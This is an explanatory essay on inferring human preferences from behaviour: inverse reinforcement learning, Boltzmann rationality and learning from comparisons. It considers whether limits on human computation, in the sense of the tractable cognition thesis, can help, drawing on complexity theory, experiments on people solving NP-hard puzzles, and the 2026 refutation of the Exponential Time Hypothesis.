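# Limits on human computation as evidence about human preferences

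## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and why limits on thinking matter

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what that person does. Economists have worked on it for decades, and AI researchers took it up around 2000 as a way to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write down. Every method needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions, because an action is evidence of a want only if the two are connected in some regular way. The usual assumption is that people choose the best available option, with some random error. Often they cannot, because finding the best option would take more calculation than a human brain can do in the time available. Some researchers propose including that limit in the assumption, hoping to make wants easier to infer.

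### Reward functions, policies and rationality models

A reward function represents what a person wants as numbers. It gives a value to each state she can be in and each action she can take there. A function that gives values to whole outcomes instead, such as a holiday, is usually called a utility function. A policy is the rule, possibly random, for what she does in each situation. A rationality model takes a reward function and returns the policy that a person with those wants would follow. Some papers call it a planner, others a behavioural model.

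A driver's reward function might subtract one point for each minute on the road and five points for a toll. Her policy might be to use the toll bridge at rush hour and the old road at weekends. The rationality model "she takes whichever route loses her the fewest points" predicts her policy from her reward function. It also allows an observer to infer her reward function from her policy. If she pays the toll only when the bridge saves more than five minutes, then avoiding the toll is worth five minutes to her.

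This reversal is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the reverse problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". They wanted to use it to explain how humans and animals learn, and to build machines that behave well without a hand-written goal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the method alongside a related one in economics that dates from the 1980s. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the recommendations based on this improved route quality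 by 16 to 24%.

The word "optimal" in Ng and Russell's definition is a rationality model, and a strict one.

### Boltzmann rationality

Someone who takes the slower road once, by a slip, upsets any learner that assumes perfect choice. No reward function that simply favours speed fits all her trips any more. The standard repair is Boltzmann rationality, a rationality model in which better options are exponentially more likely:

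P(c) ∝ exp(β·U(c))

P(c) is the probability that she chooses option c, U(c) is the option's value to her, and ∝ means "is proportional to". β measures how reliably she chooses the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

With two options, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals β times the gap in value. Suppose she picks A over B 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. If β = 1, she values A more than B by about 1. If β = 2, the gap is only about 0.5, because a more reliable chooser produces the same split with a smaller gap. These choices alone are not enough to determine which β is right. Her choices also depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to the value of both options would not change them, as Rawat and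 Rust point out.

Someone therefore has to choose or estimate β, and a bad value can seriously mislead the learner. Suppose the learner is weighing two hypotheses, that A is better by 2 and that B is better by 2, and the person chooses B once. With β = 1, that choice favours the second hypothesis by about 7 to 1. With β = 5, it favours it by about 22,000 to 1, and if the choice was a mistake, the learner will need a good deal of contrary evidence to correct its conclusion. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives theoretical and experimental support for the general point that overestimating β is especially harmful.

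The formula is appealing because it covers almost any human signal, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. It requires a set of options that the person chose from and a link between each option and something a robot might do. A comparison is a choice between two displayed behaviours. A demonstration is a choice from all the behaviours the person could have shown. Switching the robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it running.

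Economists derive nearly the same mathematics by assuming instead that the person always picks the best option but acts partly on considerations that the observer cannot see. Under that assumption, none of the 27% of choices that went to B were mistakes.

### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations don't help when people cannot perform the task themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and say which they preferred. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The system fitted a reward function to the answers, using the two-option case of the Boltzmann formula (the Bradley–Terry model), and trained a policy to earn that reward while more comparisons came in. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour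 of human time.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because its predicted error rate falls towards zero as the gap in value grows, whereas real raters make some errors however obvious the difference. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted success rate at 95%. Even with this change, the mistakes in the model are random, with no systematic bias.

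### When the mistake has a direction

Suppose a person can take one of two paths. Path one gives a reward of 3 now. Path two gives 1 now and x later, and an observer wants to learn x. She takes path one. If the observer assumes she adds up all the rewards on each path, he will infer that 3 is more than 1 + x, so x is below 2. But she may look only one step ahead. Then she compares only 3 with 1, and would take path one even if x were 10.

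A learner that assumes the person is far-sighted still misjudges her preferences when it allows for noise in her choices. Let β be 1, both for the person and in the learner's model of her. She compares only 3 with 1, so she takes path one about 88% of the time, whatever x is. A far-sighted person would take it that often only if x were 0, so the learner estimates that x is 0, and further observations make it more certain. An assistant built on that estimate would steer her away from something she values at 10.

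Real people are somewhere between these extremes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a model that allows people to plan only a short way ahead, and to a depth that varies with the situation. They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The model predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time in the road-crossing task, compared with 55% for a standard model with no such limit. On the highway, the figures were 72% and 63%. The gain in predicting behaviour is clear, but it is weaker evidence about what people want, because the inferred reward function was consistent with the one from the standard model.

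Rawat and Rust find "relatively little" work on how to infer the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, although they regard the assumption that people plan perfectly as plainly false. They note that the chess program AlphaZero beats every human, so humans cannot be optimal at chess.

### Why people do not simply look further ahead

Looking ahead takes computation, and the amount needed can grow very fast. For example, someone running errands may want the shortest route that visits every stop. There are 3,628,800 possible orders for ten stops and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. A computer that checked a million orders a second would take under four seconds to check every order for ten stops and about 77,000 years for twenty.

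Putting names in alphabetical order is easier. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for 10 names and 190 for 20, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of names. A method runs in polynomial time when its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A problem with such a method is called tractable, and P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems.

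NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. "Is there a route through these 20 stops shorter than 30 kilometres?" is in NP because anyone with a candidate route can add up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Finding the shortest round of errands, which textbooks call the travelling salesperson problem, is NP-hard. Some methods are much faster than trying every order, but no known method solves this or any other NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

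No one has proved that such a method is impossible, either. This is the P versus NP question, which remains open. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a standard NP-hard logic puzzle grows exponentially. OpenAI's AI found the refutation, and the proof-checking software Lean was used to check it. The refutation does not establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* It also doesn't help anyone plan errands, because the new algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

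NP-hardness also describes the worst case. Many rounds of errands are easy to plan, and some hard problems can be solved quickly when a certain feature of the input is small, which computer scientists call fixed-parameter tractability. Still, a rationality model in which people always find the shortest route quickly assumes an ability that no known machine has.

People use mental shortcuts to plan errands, and the resulting choices can look like preferences. For example, a person lives on a straight street, with a baker 1 kilometre to the east, a chemist 2 kilometres to the west and a library 5 kilometres to the east. The shortest walk that visits all three goes west first and covers 9 kilometres. If she always goes to the nearest remaining place, she visits the baker, doubles back to the chemist and then walks to the library, covering 11 kilometres. A learner that assumes she chose the best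 route would most obviously explain the extra 2 kilometres by inferring that she badly wanted to reach the baker first, even though she may have no such preference.

### The argument in four premises

If a learner knew that people must rely on shortcuts of this kind, it might avoid the false conclusion about the baker. Put generally, the case for using limits on thinking as evidence about preferences has four premises:

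1. Human thinking is tractable: people cannot solve problems that need more computation than they have.
2. This narrows the range of rationality models that could be true of people.
3. The narrower range helps a learner to recover preferences.
4. A wrong rationality model does enough harm for that help to matter.

Section 2.1 of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states the argument most fully for AI, starting from a practical difficulty. Many decisions are intractable to solve optimally, so neither perfect choice nor perfect choice plus noise is a plausible model of how people decide. A designer could build a list of known human biases into the learner, but psychologists have surely not found them all, and each missing bias is a source of false inferences. The learner could instead infer people's biases from data along with their preferences, but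 then nothing restricts it to sensible biases, and the same behaviour can fit the hypothesis that people are trying to get what they least want.

They propose giving the learner an inductive bias, a leaning toward some models before it sees any data. The bias comes from resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make the best use of limited thinking. The learner would start with probabilities over how long people compute and how complex a picture of the world they use. It could then recognise that a plan had failed and look for the goal behind it. It would not rule out x = 10 after watching a hurried person take path one. It would lean more towards x below 2 if she had studied the map for ten minutes first, because their scheme gives more weight to choices that follow longer deliberation.

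Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a research direction. They write that it "may avoid" the problem of absurd explanations, but in section 2.1 they report no new experiment to show that it does. Their inductive bias is also a stronger assumption than tractability. A tractability limit rules out only those rationality models that require impossible computation. Adding 1 to x is easy, so the limit rules out neither the far-sighted nor the one-step account of the two paths. A learner that assumes resource rationality can favour one account over the other, but only if it has some idea of how much effort looking ahead takes the person.

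The premise about harm is also open to doubt. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* includes evidence that a Boltzmann model can approximate many known systematic biases once β is learned from data, and that learning β improves the inferred rewards. If treating human errors as noise usually works well enough, a more accurate model of human thinking would add little.

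### Human judgments as training data

The question has become more pressing since the work with two-second video clips. Developers now train language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, typically using the same two-option formula. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) finds human judgments at every stage of alignment training, from curating the data to auditing the finished system, and calls their cognitive and social properties "strikingly under-examined". The judgments are also getting harder. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people who must rate code without being able to tell, just from reading it, whether it will run.

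Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a near-even split between two answers can mean either that they are about equally good or that one is much better in a way that takes effort to notice, for instance because the other is fluent but subtly misleading. Suppose the better answer is worth 4 more, but the judges look so briefly that their effective β is 0.05. They pick it 55% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 estimates the gap at 0.2, and more votes from equally hurried judges will not correct this error.

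## The claim that minds can only compute what is tractable

The first of the four premises, that human thinking is tractable, comes from cognitive science, where researchers call it the tractable cognition thesis and use it to test theories of how people see, reason and plan. In *Tractable Cognition*, the psychologist Iris van Rooij (2003) wrote that "only tractably computable functions describe cognitive systems".

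The argument for this claim starts from the fact that a brain is a physical object with limited space and time. It then treats each mental capacity as a mathematical function, a rule that gives an output for every input. For planning errands, the input is a list of stops with the distances between them, and the output is the order in which the person visits them. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no method computes an NP-hard function in polynomial time for every input. A theory that implies people can do this must therefore be false or incomplete.

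Computer scientists widely accept that reasonable models of computation, including neural networks, differ in speed by at most a polynomial amount, as Stenseke (2023) explains in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. A problem that is intractable on one of them is therefore intractable on the others, so replacing the brain with another kind of computer would make little difference to which problems are tractable.

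A theory that requires people to solve an intractable problem may mischaracterise what they compute, or it may only be incomplete. One example is a theory that people find the shortest route through any list of stops. If they actually walk to the nearest remaining stop each time, the theory mischaracterises them. If they find the shortest route for up to six stops but fail on longer lists, the theory is correct for short lists but too general. A proof of intractability does not show which is the case, as van Rooij (2015) points out in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*.

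Theorists often run into this problem. A table in a talk by van Rooij (2018) lists theories of belief revision, categorisation, language, planning, decision-making and vision that researchers have reported to be intractable.

### Two versions of the thesis

Van Rooij's dissertation separates two versions of this claim. P-Cognition, which she called the dominant view in 2003, defines "tractable" as computable in polynomial time. Finding the shortest round of errands is NP-hard, so it presumably fails this test, even though a person with a map can compare the 120 possible orders for five stops. FPT-Cognition, her own proposal, allows for such cases. It requires only that the function be fixed-parameter tractable for some features of the input that are small in practice.

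A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature k if some method solves every input of size n in at most f(k)·n^c steps, where c is a constant and f is any computable function of k. The number of steps can therefore grow exponentially with k, but for any fixed k it grows at most polynomially with n.

For example, suppose a host knows of 1,000 quarrels among the people she might invite to a party. She doesn't want to invite both parties to any quarrel, and she is willing to leave out at most five people. She can go down the list of quarrels and, whenever both parties are still invited, drop one of them. She makes at most five such decisions, each with two options, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible sequences of decisions. Checking each sequence takes one pass down the list, so checking them all takes 32 × 1,000 = 32,000 steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

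This method takes 2^k·n steps, where k is the number of people the host will leave out and n is the number of quarrels. If she will leave out five people, 1,000 quarrels take 32,000 steps and 2,000 quarrels take 64,000. If she will leave out ten, 1,000 quarrels take about a million steps. A method that took 2^n steps would be hopeless, because for 1,000 quarrels the number of steps has 302 digits. The host's problem, which textbooks call vertex cover, is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when she will leave out only a few people.

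A theorist who relies on FPT-Cognition therefore has more to show. She has to prove that the function is fixed-parameter tractable for some feature and give evidence that this feature is small in the situations people face. But she can keep some theories that P-Cognition would rule out, since every polynomial-time function is fixed-parameter tractable but not the other way round. *Tractability and the computational mind* (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2019) describes several cases in which P-Cognition fails and FPT-Cognition does not.

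### Locating the difficulty in a theory of analogy

Teachers often introduce the atom by comparing it to the solar system, with electrons going round the nucleus as planets go round the sun. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people draw such analogies by matching two networks. One describes the solar system and contains the objects "sun" and "planet", relations between them such as "attracts" and "revolves around", and relations between relations, such as "causes". The other describes the atom in the same way. A match is consistent if each item has at most one partner and the things that matched relations connect are matched too. The best match is the consistent one that covers the most higher-level relations.

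The structure-mapping theory of analogy requires finding the best match between two networks, which is NP-hard. Two networks of 6 items each allow 13,327 possible matches, and with 18 items each the number exceeds the seconds since the universe began. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, uses the theory to show how to find out which feature of the networks makes the problem intractable.

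Gentner and two colleagues had earlier written a program that finds analogies, and it ran more slowly when it compared a composer with a general than when it compared the solar system with the atom. The networks representing them were similar in size, with 11 items each for the composer and the general, and 11 and 9 for the solar system and the atom. But the composer and general networks were flat, with relations between objects and none between relations. The programmers suspected that this flatness slowed the program, and that repetition of the same relation did too. Other psychologists had proposed that working memory limits how many things a single relation can connect, which raised the hope that this limit keeps the search for analogies manageable.

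Van Rooij and colleagues asked, for each feature, whether structure mapping becomes fixed-parameter tractable when that feature is small. One slow program would not prove that it doesn't, because a different program might be fast on the same networks. To prove it, they translated a problem already known to be fixed-parameter intractable into structure mapping while keeping the feature small. A fast method for those networks would then also solve the other problem quickly.

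None of the suspected causes explains the difficulty, because structure mapping stays hard when the networks are far from flat, when each relation appears only a few times, and when relations connect only a few things. The difficulty depends on the number of objects. When that number is small, a fast method exists however many relations there are. The solar system and the atom have two objects each, while the composer and general networks have six. The number of objects may matter so much because the possible pairings grow quickly with it. There are 7 ways to pair off some, all or none of two objects with two others, and 13,327 ways to do it with six and six. Once the objects are paired, the consistency rule greatly narrows the choice of partners for the relations.

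So the theory could be true of people, provided they draw analogies between situations with few objects, but the proofs do not show that they do. The finding about objects needs no unproved assumption because it rests on a working algorithm. The findings that rule out the other features as sources of intractability assume that certain problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 removed one reason to believe this but did not disprove it, since a hypothesis can be false while its consequences are true (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

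### Do mental shortcuts get round the problem?

Many cognitive scientists respond to a proof that a theory is intractable by saying that people use heuristics, shortcuts that are fast and often right. People surely do use them, and Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object only to keeping the intractable theory alongside the heuristic.

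A psychologist might claim that people find the shortest walk, and that they do so by always going to the nearest remaining place. These claims make different predictions on the street with the baker, the chemist and the library, where the shortest walk starts with the chemist but the nearest place is the baker. At most one of the predictions can be right. She can repair her theory by dropping the claim about the shortest walk and keeping the shortcut as her description of what people do. That description is consistent with the tractable cognition thesis, because finding the nearest place is easy. Someone inferring preferences would make the same repair by putting the shortcut into the rationality model.

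Unless P equals NP, any fast shortcut for an NP-hard function gives wrong answers for infinitely many inputs. Van Rooij and her co-authors prove this in response to a possible defence of the intractable theory, that the shortcut errs too rarely to matter. If the shortcut were wrong for only finitely many inputs, someone could store the right answers to those inputs in a table, look there first and use the shortcut for everything else. That would be a fast and exact method for an NP-hard function, which would mean that P equals NP. The errors may still be too rare to matter, because all of them might involve lists of thousands of stops that no one will ever have to visit.

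Using several shortcuts fails in a similar way. If, for every list of stops, at least one of ten fast shortcuts found the shortest route, a person could run all ten and keep the shortest result, and she would again have a fast exact method. So there must be some lists for which none of the ten finds the shortest route.

Lowering the standard sometimes makes a task easier. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, for instance, rejected the ideal that people draw every appropriate conclusion from their beliefs and required only that they draw some of them. But a "good enough" answer can be as hard to find as the best one. Suppose someone has to say yes or no to a number of invitations while trying to meet a list of conditions, such as "yes to Anna, or no to Ben, or yes to Carl". Meeting all the conditions is NP-hard, but meeting half is easy, because she can answer at random and, if she has met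 fewer than half, reverse every answer. A condition is unmet only if every answer it mentions went the wrong way, so the reversal meets it. A theory on which people settle for good enough therefore still needs a proof that their standard is low enough, or their inputs restricted enough, to make the task tractable.

### Getting close to the best answer

Bayesian theories, which say that people update their beliefs by the rules of probability, are often defended on the grounds that a person who cannot find the best answer might still get reliably close to it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, tests this defence on one computation. It takes a set of observations, a set of hypotheses and the probabilities that connect them, and marks each hypothesis as true or false so that the whole combination is as probable as possible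 given the observations. A doctor faces this kind of problem when weighing several possible illnesses against a list of symptoms. Many Bayesian theories use the same computation, including models of vision, language and how people work out one another's goals.

Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find one whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, for any threshold between 0 and 1. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that approximating the probabilities in such networks by random sampling is also intractable in general.

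Yet approximate methods often run fast and give good answers in practice. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij attribute this to the methods being tried on manageable networks of probabilities, since approximation alone would not guarantee such results. When a network is close enough to a simple branching tree, even the exact answer is quick to compute.

Whether approximation is possible also depends on what "close" means. For errands, if it means close in length and a detour is never shorter than the direct way, a method from the 1970s quickly finds a round at most 50% longer than the shortest one. It can be harder to find an answer that makes nearly all the same choices as the best one. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people accept or reject beliefs so as to satisfy as many constraints between them as possible, which is an NP-hard problem. Suppose a fast method always gave an answer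 that differed from the best one on at most two beliefs. With 20 beliefs, there are only 211 ways to change at most two of them, so someone could try each and keep the best result. The number of changes to try grows only with the square of the number of beliefs, so this would be a fast exact method, which is impossible unless P equals NP.

The same reasoning applies to the order of a person's errands, if an order counts as close to the best one when only a fixed number of swaps separate them. This is a concern for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour, because the observer draws conclusions from the order. A person may reliably walk a nearly shortest route and still visit the shops in a very different order from the ideal one.

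Some intractable functions have useful approximations. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, regard these functions as exceptions and leave anyone who relies on such an approximation to prove that it exists.

### Behaving "as if"

Economists have long had a different answer, which many psychologists share. In their view, people behave as if they had calculated the best option, and a theory of optimal choice describes that behavior but leaves open how people produce it. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compared people to birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Rationality models in inverse reinforcement learning are usually meant this way too. Researchers who use Boltzmann rationality don't believe that a driver at the toll bridge calculates exponentials.

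Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues reply that intractability is a property of the function, whatever method computes it. If a driver's choices matched the best route for every possible map, some process in her would be finding those routes, whether or not it was conscious or resembled arithmetic. No fast process could do this for every map unless P equals NP.

A brain might avoid the computation altogether by exploiting some physical process that does not count as computing. Some researchers have claimed, for example, that soap bubbles quickly solve the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest network that joins a set of points, but such claims have not held up. No one knows a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems, even for quantum computers.

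A person might instead look up an answer that evolution or long experience has already supplied. This could explain a fixed habit, but it is much less plausible for flexible abilities, which have too many possible inputs. In a town with 1,000 addresses there are about 3 × 10^41 different sets of 20 stops, and no brain could store an answer for each. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) raises a related difficulty for resource rationality, arguing that it shifts part of the explanation of tractable thinking to evolution.

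Van Rooij and her colleagues accept one sense of "as if". People may compute a simpler function that gives the same answers as the intractable one over the range of inputs they normally meet, but different answers outside it. They also grant that an intractable theory can be a useful working hypothesis for a time. These concessions help economists, who mostly want to predict behaviour, more than they help someone inferring preferences. Wherever the simpler function differs from the optimum, a learner that assumes the optimum will attribute the difference to a preference the person doesn't have, as it did with the baker.

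### Worst cases that may never occur

A function can be NP-hard because of inputs that people never encounter. If the inputs they do encounter are easy, a proof of NP-hardness does not show that people cannot compute the function on those inputs. NP-hardness on unrestricted inputs is therefore not enough reason to reject a theory that says people compute the function.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues accept the point and build it into their method. They return to Chater and Oaksford's birds, which fly well in ordinary weather but cannot cope with a violent storm. An explanation of how the birds fly has to include the weather in which they can. Similarly, a theorist who finds that her function is intractable should propose limits on the inputs that describe normal conditions, and then check whether the function is tractable within those limits. She has to specify the limits, not just appeal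 to "normal" inputs. If the function is tractable within them, she can test the restricted theory against data. If no plausible limits make it tractable, she has to change the theory. For errands, the restricted theory might be that people find the shortest round for up to seven stops, since seven stops can be visited in only 5,040 orders.

Tractability describes how fast the work grows with the size of the input, so it can be a poor guide to difficulty when inputs are small. At n = 10, a method that takes 2^n steps needs 1,024, while a polynomial method that takes n^4 steps needs 10,000. At n = 20, the exponential method needs about a million steps and the polynomial one 160,000. So for a choice among a handful of options, we can't infer much about whether a person can solve a problem from its being NP-hard, and she may be unable to solve one that is polynomial. The claim has more force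 for abilities with larger inputs, such as vision, learning a language or deciding what to believe. Experiments are needed to show whether people struggle more with the problems that computer scientists classify as hard.

### Which rationality models survive

A rationality model is itself a function, so the tractable cognition thesis applies to it directly.

In Stenseke's example, a salad bar offers 30 ingredients, some of which taste good alone and terrible together. There are about 1.07 billion possible salads, and a diner who imagined one each second would need roughly 34 years to consider them all. If the ingredients can interact in any way at all, "she picks the best salad" is not a believable rationality model. Adding random error does not solve the problem. In the Boltzmann formula with a very high β, she still nearly always picks the best salad, which she would first have to find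 among the billion. With β at 0, the choice is easy, but we can infer nothing about her tastes from it.

Many other models are tractable. She might take every ingredient that she likes on its own, which requires 30 judgments. She might start with an empty plate and keep adding whatever improves the salad most, which requires at most 465. She might consider only salads of up to three ingredients, of which there are 4,525. Endless variations on these models are tractable too. Van Rooij notes that for any mental capacity there are infinitely many wrong theories, and that many of them look plausible given the data. She presents tractability as one constraint on the candidates, which theorists can combine with others such as rationality.

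The remaining models can imply completely different preferences. Suppose the diner takes tomatoes and pineapple and nothing else. If she compared all 435 possible pairs and chose the best, she likes that combination more than any other pair, but if she judged each ingredient separately, she may find the two disgusting together.

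## Whether theoretical hardness predicts what people find hard

A proof that a problem is NP-hard does not show how well a person will do on an instance with a dozen items in a few minutes. Psychologists and economists have studied this by giving volunteers NP-hard problems and measuring how often they succeed and how hard they try.

### Packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and a person tries to pick the most valuable set whose total weight stays within a limit. Shopping on a budget has the same form, with prices in place of weights.

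An obvious shortcut is to take items in order of value per kilogram, skipping any that no longer fit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and there are three items: a radio (6 kg, $90), a clock (5 kg, $70) and a vase (5 kg, $60). The radio goes in first, at $15 a kilogram, and then nothing else fits. But the clock and the vase together are worth $130. Someone who packs the clock first and then follows the shortcut will find this better set, because the radio no longer fits and the vase does.

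This suggests measuring difficulty by the number of items a solver has to place correctly before the shortcut completes the best set. Computer scientists call this number Sahni-k, and in the example it is one. With twelve items, there are 12 ways to place one item first, 66 to place two and 220 to place three, so a solver who doesn't know where to start has more combinations to try as Sahni-k rises.

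Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave volunteers knapsacks of around a dozen items, graded by this measure. Success fell as the measure rose, and only a minority of participants found the best set. Those who found it often did so quickly but seemed not to realise they had. Participants also kept searching well past the point where more effort helped. Yet they did better on the harder knapsacks when judged by the value they packed, probably because a hard knapsack tends to have many sets worth nearly as much as the best one.

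Twelve items allow only 4,096 sets, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. NP-hardness concerns how quickly the work grows as items are added, and people were failing before it had grown much.

These failures can mislead anyone inferring preferences from choices. If a person values the radio at $90 and the clock and vase together at $130 but packs only the radio, an observer who assumes she chose the best set will wrongly conclude that she values the radio more than the other two together.

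*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) uses results on human performance to argue against the standard economic theory of choice, which assumes that people can rank all their options. In one example, a shopper chooses from ten goods, which can be combined into 1,024 baskets. Comparing every pair of baskets takes 523,776 comparisons, and finding the best one takes only 1,023. The paper mistakenly says that ranking the baskets could take up to 102,247,563 comparisons, which is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed. The argument is stronger when there are more goods. Forty goods make over a trillion baskets, about thirteen for every neuron in the brain, and the paper notes that a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items.

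### Easy and hard instances of one problem

No single puzzle is hard in an absolute sense, because a program could store its answer. So a measure of difficulty for one puzzle has to refer either to a particular method, as Sahni-k does, or to a large family of similar puzzles.

The puzzle about invitations, known as 3-SAT, shows how the second kind of measure works. Each condition mentions three people, as in "yes to Anna, or no to Ben, or yes to Carl". With 20 invitations there are about a million possible sets of answers, and a random set meets any given condition with probability 7/8. With 40 random conditions, about 5,000 sets meet all of them on average, so a solution is easy to find. With 200 conditions there is almost never a solution, and contradictions turn up quickly. With 85 conditions there are about 12 solutions on average, but many lists of conditions have none. Computer programs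 typically take longest in this middle range, at a little over four conditions per invitation. The ratio of conditions to invitations therefore predicts difficulty before anyone tries to solve the puzzle.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested measures of this kind on people. They used 3-SAT, the knapsack problem and the travelling salesperson problem, in which the solver looks for a short route through a set of points. The measures predicted both performance and effort in a similar way for all three problems. An earlier knapsack study by the same group found that people put more effort into the harder instances but still made worse decisions on them.

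The amount of computation an instance needs seems to limit how well people solve it, and extra effort does not fully make up for this. That supports the general idea behind the tractable cognition thesis. But the studies compared easy and hard instances of problems that are all NP-hard, so they don't show that the limit of human ability falls at the boundary between polynomial and NP-hard problems. People also fail at many polynomial tasks, such as multiplying two eight-digit numbers in their heads.

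### Drawing short routes

People do surprisingly well at the travelling salesperson problem when they can see it. In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, MacGregor and Ormerod (1996) asked people to draw the shortest closed tour through 10 or 20 points on a page. The tours people drew were usually only a few per cent longer than the shortest possible. Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) later tested problems with 10 to 120 points and found that the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points.

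Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, but people draw tours that are only nearly shortest, so their success doesn't show that they can solve the NP-hard problem. Their drawing time grows in proportion to the number of points, which suggests that they use a fast shortcut that relies on the layout of the points. The knapsack results fit the same pattern, since people often missed the best set but packed one of high value.

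The travelling salesperson problem is also easier for points on a flat page than in general. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, such as air fares, it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the cheapest. If a detour is never shorter than the direct way, the 1970s method guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest, and a 2020 result improved that guarantee by an amount too small to matter, as Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts. For points on a flat page, polynomial-time methods can get as close to the shortest tour as anyone likes, although the work grows quickly as the permitted error shrinks.

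Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to how well computers perform. Lance Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems (the hardest problems in NP), including travelling salesperson problems. A proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't show how often difficult inputs occur or how much worse a quick answer would be than the best one.

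### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The theorems rest on assumptions, and some of those assumptions changed in October 2026. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of invitations. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. That exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false.

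Anthropic reached the same conclusion independently. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input. Simpler proofs followed, including an elementary 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The gain from the new algorithm grows extremely slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent still equals n with 65,536 invitations and drops to half of n only with 2^256, or about 10^77. The actual algorithm helps only on far larger inputs. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (invitations and conditions, in the example). That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable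 universe has about 80. A simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

Someone could still find a version with a lower threshold, but Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

The result also doesn't speed up the other problems in the human experiments. Computational Complexity explains that translating a travelling salesperson problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. The best known method for the general problem still takes roughly 2^n steps for n stops. For subset sum, a special case of the knapsack problem in which the chosen numbers must add up to an exact target, the best known method still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers.

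Theorems that relied on the hypothesis now need another basis, and many can be recovered in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It allows a running time whose exponent is slightly smaller than the length of the input, but not one whose exponent is the length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. For a travelling salesperson problem with n points on a flat surface, the old hypothesis ruled out any exact method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The weaker one still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. Either bound would mean that no polynomial-time method exists.

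### Claims about fixed-parameter tractability

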